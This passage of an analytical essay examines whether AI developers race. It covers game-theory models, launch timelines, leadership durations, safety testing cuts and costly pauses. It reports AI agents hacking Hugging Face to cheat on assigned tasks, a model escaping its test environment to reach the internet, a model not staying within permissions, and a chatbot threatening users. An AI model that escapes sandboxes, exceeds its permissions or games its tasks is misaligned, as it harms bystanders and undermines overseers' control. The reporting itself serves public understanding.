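The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the danger only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, a slower pace would make things worse, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. The cell phone was not dangerous in this way, and its delay cost users billions of dollars.

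The replacement argument also undermines one of the usual reasons for going ahead. If the technology would arrive on the same day without a particular developer, that developer can't claim credit for bringing its benefits sooner. It can still say that it would be more careful than its replacement, but it needs evidence for that.

### What lowers the cost of restraint

The models suggest four conditions that make restraint cheaper.

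A long lead helps if a small cut in safety can't close the gap. In "Racing to the Precipice", a leader that is ahead by 0.5 can maintain full safety when enmity is 0.5. A lead is less useful when luck matters more. In Gan's main example, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the market, which falls to 44 percent if it waits six months. If all three laboratories are level, the same wait lowers a laboratory's chance from 33 to 24 percent. Waiting therefore lowers the leader's chance slightly more, by 11 points rather than 9, but the leader is still the most likely to win.

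A leader loses much less by holding back if followers depend on its work. In the two-developer game, suppose the follower can only copy, so it always moves at the leader's pace. The leader then gets 50 for being slow and 50 − 250p for being fast, so being slow is better whenever there is any risk. A leader can also offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Sharing can backfire, however, if it gives a laggard that had no hope of winning a reasonable chance.

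If equally matched laboratories all published their findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Publishing late or keeping some research private would partly restore the competition.

Customers who value safety can reward the slower developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people find out about unsafe developers and refuse to use their products. Suppose that, in the two-developer game with p at 0.1, customers who discover that a lone fast developer was careless give the whole prize to its slow rival. If both developers are fast, customers have no safer one to choose, so the two still split the prize. If the chance of discovery is above 22 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, and if it is above 50 percent, being slow is better even against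 a fast rival. But customers have to find out in time and be free to switch, unlike the Xbox 360 owners whose games tied them to a faulty console.

Rules that bind every developer remove the fear of being the only one to slow down, provided they cover what developers compete on. In Gan's main example, racing laboratories put 5 percent of their computing power into safety. If a rule forced them all to put in 25 percent, they would serve fewer customers and raise the share for research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent but remain far higher than under a rule that limited their pace. A rule also has to bind everyone who could win the prize, because if one capable developer is outside it, those inside face a fast rival again.

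## Has AI development behaved like the earlier races?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry, partly because it was worried about rivals. In mid-November 2022 its staff were preparing GPT-4, a much more capable language model, for release the following year. The New York Times later reported that executives told them to put out a chatbot based on an older model first, partly because another company might release one before GPT-4 was ready. ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later, on 30 November, and had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. Other companies could see from this how large the market might be, as they had from the iPhone's early sales.

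### Who entered, and what they spent

Google, Meta and several Chinese companies already had language models, but none had released a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT. Within five months of its release, Google, Baidu and Alibaba had announced chatbots. So had Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. New companies followed, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

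AI developers attracted large investments from the start. Microsoft reportedly agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September. Some entrants soon gave up. Inflection, a chatbot company, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but nine months later Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

Most of the money now goes on data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection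 that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. That would be about six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

Only part of this spending goes toward trying to build the best model. Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and rent out computing power to many customers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the chief executives of both companies have said they are comfortable letting others lead, though both companies still have teams working on their own models. AI easily passes the test of entry, but two of the four biggest spenders are partly supplying other developers.

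### Which launches were reactions to a rival

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and moving teams from other work to AI products. The following month it described an internal presentation that listed more than 20 products for 2023 and proposed a "green lane" to get products through ethics reviews faster. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to show its own. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021, so ChatGPT affected the timing of Google's release much more than its decision to develop the technology.

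Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a weaker example. It used GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, and people in India were using an early version of the chatbot before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success may have led Microsoft to launch the Bing chatbot sooner, but the company was planning to challenge Google's search engine anyway.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best released model on many tests, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out four days later, but the company had announced it in December and promised to release it around the end of January.

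Other responses to DeepSeek look more like changes of plan. Alibaba released a model on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese offices are closed. Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing its models, and in August the company released its first downloadable language models since 2019. Launch dates alone would not show that DeepSeek had made OpenAI more open.

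The best evidence that one company's launch sped up another comes from late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products and reassigned people to improve ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though the Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date. Even if she was right, Gemini 3 led OpenAI to delay products that would have earned it money.

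Launches that come close together are much weaker evidence of a race. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on 9 November, Google on 10 November and OpenAI on 17 November, and describes OpenAI's as an answer to the others. A company can move a release by a few days or weeks, but it can't train such a model in eight days, and most of the work begins long before anyone knows the rivals' dates. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, enough for many launches to fall in the same week by chance.

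Rising budgets are also ambiguous evidence of a race, as they were among the drug companies that Cockburn and Henderson studied. All four big spenders raised their spending plans during 2026, but fast-growing demand for cloud computing gave them all the same reason to do so. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent in a year, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Fear of rivals probably matters as well. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that it would be riskier to be too slow.

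### How long leads last

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how long each leading model stayed on top. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, each keeping it for less than 100 days and the median for about seven weeks.

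The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models, and a company often overtakes itself. Adding up the days by company, from Epoch's dates and scores, gives longer leads:

| Company on top | Its leading models, with days at the top | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, from September 2024 | o1-mini (96), o1 (98) | 194 days |
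| OpenAI, from June 2025 or earlier | o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61), GPT-5 Pro (42) | at least 161 days |
| Google, from November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (23) | 23 days |

Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but the margin of error on each score is several points, so the two were effectively tied. Gemini 3 Pro's lead, which had so alarmed OpenAI, had lasted 23 days.

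Several developers were still close to the lead in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's newest model had passed Google's on a different index. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, at the end of November.

#### The followers

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it, whereas a company such as OpenAI keeps its best models on its own computers. Epoch AI measured how far behind the open models are. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average had been three months.

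Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests their makers have not seen, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

Test scores can miss changes in how useful the followers' models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think the Chinese open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Customers may therefore have had a better alternative to the leaders' models in 2026 than in 2025, even though the measured gap had grown.

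#### Compared with phones and consoles

The first console of a generation usually had a year or two before its main rival arrived, and the iPhone had about 16 months before the first Android phone. Leads in AI are much shorter. These leads are not quite comparable, though, because a Dreamcast buyer in 1999 could not yet buy a PlayStation 2, while a user of the second-best AI model gives up only some quality.

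A brief lead in AI is also harder to turn into a lasting one. A console owner who switches must buy a new machine and new games. A company that pays to use an AI model can often switch by changing a few lines of software, though its staff may be used to the old one. A developer that releases a model a few weeks late therefore loses less, because customers who leave can come back just as easily.

Companies that started late have done well. Anthropic opened its chatbot to the public more than seven months after ChatGPT came out. According to Parekh, by November 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI. Siegler writes that Google started slowly, regained the lead or came close, and then fell behind again. But Google had the money and researchers to survive a bad year, which a small company like Inflection lacked.

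### Did the hurry cut into safety?

Bard is one of the clearest cases. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tested it called it "a pathological liar" and that one begged the company not to launch it. The head of the team that reviewed AI products for ethical problems reportedly changed a risk assessment that said Bard was not ready. She replied that she had corrected mistakes in the assessment and added further risks.

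Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. In February 2023, days after the Bing chatbot's public launch, it threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is the closest parallel in AI to RIM's touchscreen phone, which had too little time for testing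 because competition set its launch date. Unlike RIM's phone, GPT-4o didn't turn out to have the kind of fault that the tests for catastrophic risks were meant to find.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities now had only days. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests mainly detect problems their designers anticipated.

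Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. When a document is late, outsiders can't check the safety tests while the model is already in use, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late.

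A written policy is stronger evidence that rivalry affects safety than any of these reports. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to relax them only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to say publicly that it had done so.

#### Independent grades

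The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index was still the latest in early December. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. They used public information and the companies' survey answers. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) lists grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

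The panel also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened earlier safety commitments, which it called "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute worries that this will push other companies to lower their standards.

The grades themselves don't show a general decline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades are the same as a year earlier, when Google DeepMind had a C−. Companies near the front got better grades than those further behind, as expected if falling behind makes developers careless. But the companies further behind also have smaller safety teams, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Mistral objects that the criteria don't suit open models.

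Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to score companies only on what they disclose, such as the data they train on. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the indicators had changed.

The evidence that developers cut testing time and published less is fairly good, and a rival's launch was clearly part of the reason in the cases of Bard and GPT-4o. It is harder to tell how much this reduced safety, because no outside body regularly measures how safe the models are. Hill and Stein, by contrast, could use the Protein Data Bank to measure the quality of protein structures.

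### Where AI differs from phones and consoles

Unlike phones, AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and looking at internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

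The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and that it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Part of Anthropic's faster growth could be catching up. On Epoch's index, its best model was about 4 points behind the leader in November 2025 and 0.3 points behind in June 2026.

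If METR is right about the cause, much of the recent acceleration would have happened even without rivals. That part is therefore not evidence that rivalry sped up AI development, just as acceleration from cheaper chips would not be.

Followers can also learn from the leader's product in a way that console makers could not. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude.

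Developers respond by sharing less. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the information was commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Such secrecy may well slow the followers, but it also prevents rivals from seeing whether a developer is holding back its own development.

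Finally, AI can harm people who never chose to use it. Faulty Xbox 360s harmed their owners and Microsoft. In July 2026, by contrast, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes that they did it to cheat on their assigned tasks. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this case, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier. Restraint is cheaper for developers when customers reward safety, but that does little for bystanders unless the law makes developers pay for the damage.

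### Could an early lead compound?

Some people think being first will matter far more in AI than it did in phones, because AI models help build other models. Scott Alexander describes the extreme case, in which a self-improving AI could turn a lead of six months into one of centuries.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out three ways this could happen between a leading and a following bloc of countries:

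- Better AI speeds up AI research.
- Wide use produces data that improves the models, which leads to wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more computing power, which produces better AI and more income.

The report tested 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Nearly all of those cases involved AI speeding up its own research, which produced the gap in a median of about 10 years and sometimes in only three. Only 82 of the 4,000 combinations produced such a gap without that speedup, almost always through computing power. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, so they don't measure how likely the outcome is. The model also leaves out other countries and alliances.

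AI can speed up research without putting the leader further ahead in time. Suppose a leader improves by 15 points a year and a follower is four months, or 5 points, behind. If each developer's pace doubles when its AI reaches a certain level, the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader, but it trails by 10 points once both have sped up. The gap in months grows only if the leader has something the follower doesn't get on reaching the same level, such as more computing power or secret research.

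So far there is little sign of this among the leading companies. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year was the longest on Epoch's index, but OpenAI could not make it permanent. Income from AI does not yet cover the spending on it either. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. According to Parekh, Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to buy computing power worth more than ten times their current yearly revenue.

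This evidence comes mostly from released models and from years when AI contributed little to research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump without lasting acceleration, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. METR's figures include models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. If other developers have equally good unreleased models, no developer is increasing its lead. Epoch's index can't show whether they do, because it ranks only models that outsiders have been able to test.

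## What have AI developers lost by holding back?

If an early lead in AI can compound, a developer that pauses for even a few weeks might never catch up. AI companies have held back models or training several times since 2022. No company has quantified what it lost, and most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Main reason it gave |
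| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its first chatbot, Claude | Summer 2022 to July 2023, with limited access in the last months | Safety testing, and fear of setting off a race |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week in February 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Its first downloadable language models since 2019 | Nearly four weeks in July and August 2025 | More safety tests |
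| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June 2026 | Skill at breaking into software |
| OpenAI | Part of its training | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A model had got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | It didn't reliably stay within its permissions |
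| Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Better security and more reliable behaviour |

### Anthropic's first chatbot

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it private. Its founders wanted more time for safety tests and worried that a release would set off a race. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the company later opened the first Claude only to users it had approved. It released Claude 2 to the general public on 11 July 2023.

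By then ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Anthropic earned much less than OpenAI for the next two years. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* put Claude's revenue at over $2 billion a year in May 2025, which was about a fifth of OpenAI's. By November 2026, though, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, so if the delay reduced its revenue, the effect didn't last.

ChatGPT still has far more individual users than Claude, so Anthropic may have lost the consumer market for good. But Anthropic might not have won that market even if it had launched first, because in 2022 it was a small company with little computing power and could hardly have served 100 million people within two months.

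The delay also failed to prevent the rush that Anthropic's founders feared. OpenAI didn't know about the delay, so it could not be reassured by it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

### Short delays in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says rivals were hurrying to release their own models. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway and later called the decision painful. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic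 released it, and the investment went ahead.

That July, Altman postponed OpenAI's downloadable models indefinitely to run more safety checks. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* quotes him explaining that OpenAI could not take a model back once it was out. The company released the models on 5 August.

Neither delay caused a visible loss, which is unsurprising. New models often slip by a few weeks for purely technical reasons.

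### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had it in February 2026 and announced it in April, but shared it only with a closed group. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the group had about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, which could use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers did. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi identifies the nearest precedent as GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 and which turned out to be harmless.

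Anthropic gave up a real lead by holding back Mythos, if its own test results are right. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 77.8 percent on a difficult software engineering test, while the best released model from another company scored 57.7 percent.

Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

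The loss doesn't show up in Anthropic's sales. Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the previous three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. That implies revenue of about $11.6 billion from April to June, even though most customers could not use Mythos for most of that period. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was only $4.6 billion.

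Anthropic might have earned even more by selling Mythos at once, but it may not have had enough chips. R&D World thinks that scarce computing power probably influenced the decision. It notes that Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside software, and that Claude's website had been working only 98.73 percent of the time over 90 days, which means about 27 hours of trouble. A company that can't serve its existing customers properly loses less by withholding a model that needs even more computing power.

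Growth did slow between July and September, and thezvi says Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in those months. But thezvi attributes this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's newer models, which some customers disliked, and to a strong new model from OpenAI. If Anthropic had sold Mythos in the spring, it might have signed up more customers then and kept them, but nobody outside the company can check this.

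The delay did bring some benefit. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos before everyone else. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had limited time to prepare. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced.

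### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research" and that some work resumed under stricter conditions. Still, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike the pause, the extra computing will continue for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring.

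In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure.

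OpenAI wasn't a listed company, so it had no share price to look at. In November it was earning somewhat less than Anthropic, but the two companies' best models were level on one index. If OpenAI lost ground in September, by November it had mostly recovered, or Anthropic had lost a similar amount.

The launch dates alone don't show whether OpenAI's 11-day pause in training kept it from launching first. OpenAI released its new flagship model in November, about a week after Anthropic and Google released theirs. If every day of the pause delayed the launch by a day, OpenAI would have launched first without it, but no outsider has seen the original plan.

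The comparison also leaves out what might have happened without the pause. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A further escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or a longer stoppage. OpenAI may therefore be better off for having paused, even if it lost time in the race.

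GPT-6.1 Astra is the case with the least evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. If the model OpenAI released on 17 November took its place, customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for an improvement. The delay might have lost OpenAI some sales, but businesses might not have wanted a model that sometimes exceeded the limits its users set.

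### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

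Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't panic, but we can't tell from the rise what Anthropic will lose by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a stock index had to buy the shares that day because the index was about to add them.

Investors also already knew about the delay, which Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October, more than three weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned in the same filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Anyone who bought shares in November could already have taken this into account.

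The six-week delay may also set Anthropic's progress back by much less than six weeks. Its researchers can keep working with the models they have and use the spare computing power for other experiments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

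Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. These waits add up because each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this promise throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

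One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't confirm that the pause was real.

### Why the cost is so hard to see

AI companies are growing so fast that outsiders could miss even a large loss. If a six-week delay had set all of Anthropic's sales back by six weeks in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue for the quarter would have been about 16 percent, or $2.7 billion, lower. Outsiders would have seen sales rise by 22 percent instead of 45 percent, and might have attributed the slower growth to the summer holidays or a rival's good model.

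Comparing a company with its rivals would normally help show what it lost by holding back, but the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back at about the same time. While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic suspended some of its tests and paused its riskier training environments because its own models had also broken into outside systems. Both companies could therefore have lost time without either falling behind the other.

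The companies also have reasons to describe the same pause differently to different audiences. Amodei and Altman are asking for rules that would bind their rivals, so it helps them to say they lost a lot by acting alone, while investors want to hear that they lost little. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company also has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of in such a document, so a warning there that pauses could hurt revenue doesn't mean the company expects them to.

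The best evidence on waiting in the cell phone industry came from telephone companies and outsiders whose start dates depended largely on regulators. There is no similar evidence for AI, because developers chose when to pause and did so for particular reasons, such as a security failure or a shortage of chips. The next best evidence would be a launch plan that a company gave to an independent auditor before it decided to wait, since at least the length of the delay would then be certain.

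The evidence still rules out the extreme form of the argument. Anthropic held back its first chatbot for about a year and Mythos for four months, yet in late 2026 it was level with the leader or ahead. Waiting can still hurt a developer, though. Both of Anthropic's long delays came when it had something close to a lead, and by 2026 it also had more than $100 billion in cash. A smaller developer that waited four months might have run out of money.

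### Safety policies with an exit

Both companies' safety rules reflect their fear of falling behind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

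The same update contained the clause that lets OpenAI relax these requirements in response to a less careful rival, once it has confirmed that the danger has changed. The clause has some logic, because a company prevents less harm by refusing to sell a dangerous tool if criminals can already get it from another company. But it also means that the least careful developer can lead a more careful one to lower its standard, even if the careful one would have lost little by keeping it.

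In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release certain models until it had adequate safeguards. TIME noted that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying. The company argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, since otherwise it would have nothing new to sell.

Anthropic soon changed some details of its safety policy. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released its first model under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. But it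 had not set out the warning signs that it had also originally promised to define.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the advice from game theory, since a developer with a long lead loses less by being cautious. The decision to hold back Mythos fits the new rule, because by Amodei's account Anthropic had a lead of several months at the time.

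Leads in AI are usually short, so a policy of delaying only when ahead will seldom require a delay. It also gives a cautious company a reason to get ahead, and its rivals then have to hurry to keep up. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model in November, when OpenAI was level with it on at least one ranking. A company can do more than its policy requires, but rivals and the public can't count on it.

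### Would China slow down too?

American companies often say that they can't slow down because Chinese ones would overtake them. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an estimate that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind the leading American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The lower figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of released models. The higher one starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past. The institute then estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of this lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation.

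ChinaTalk's author suspects that both gaps are really somewhat larger, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Besides copying answers, followers can wait for training data to become cheaper, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. The author compares this to cycling close behind another rider, who blocks most of the wind.

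A slowdown would affect the follower differently depending on what the leader slowed:

- If American companies kept building at full speed but released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for something to copy. The gap might stay the same or even grow.
- If American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it.

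The second result follows from how much computing power each improvement takes. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. American developers that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of that advantage rather than half of it. This rough calculation assumes that every doubling helps equally.

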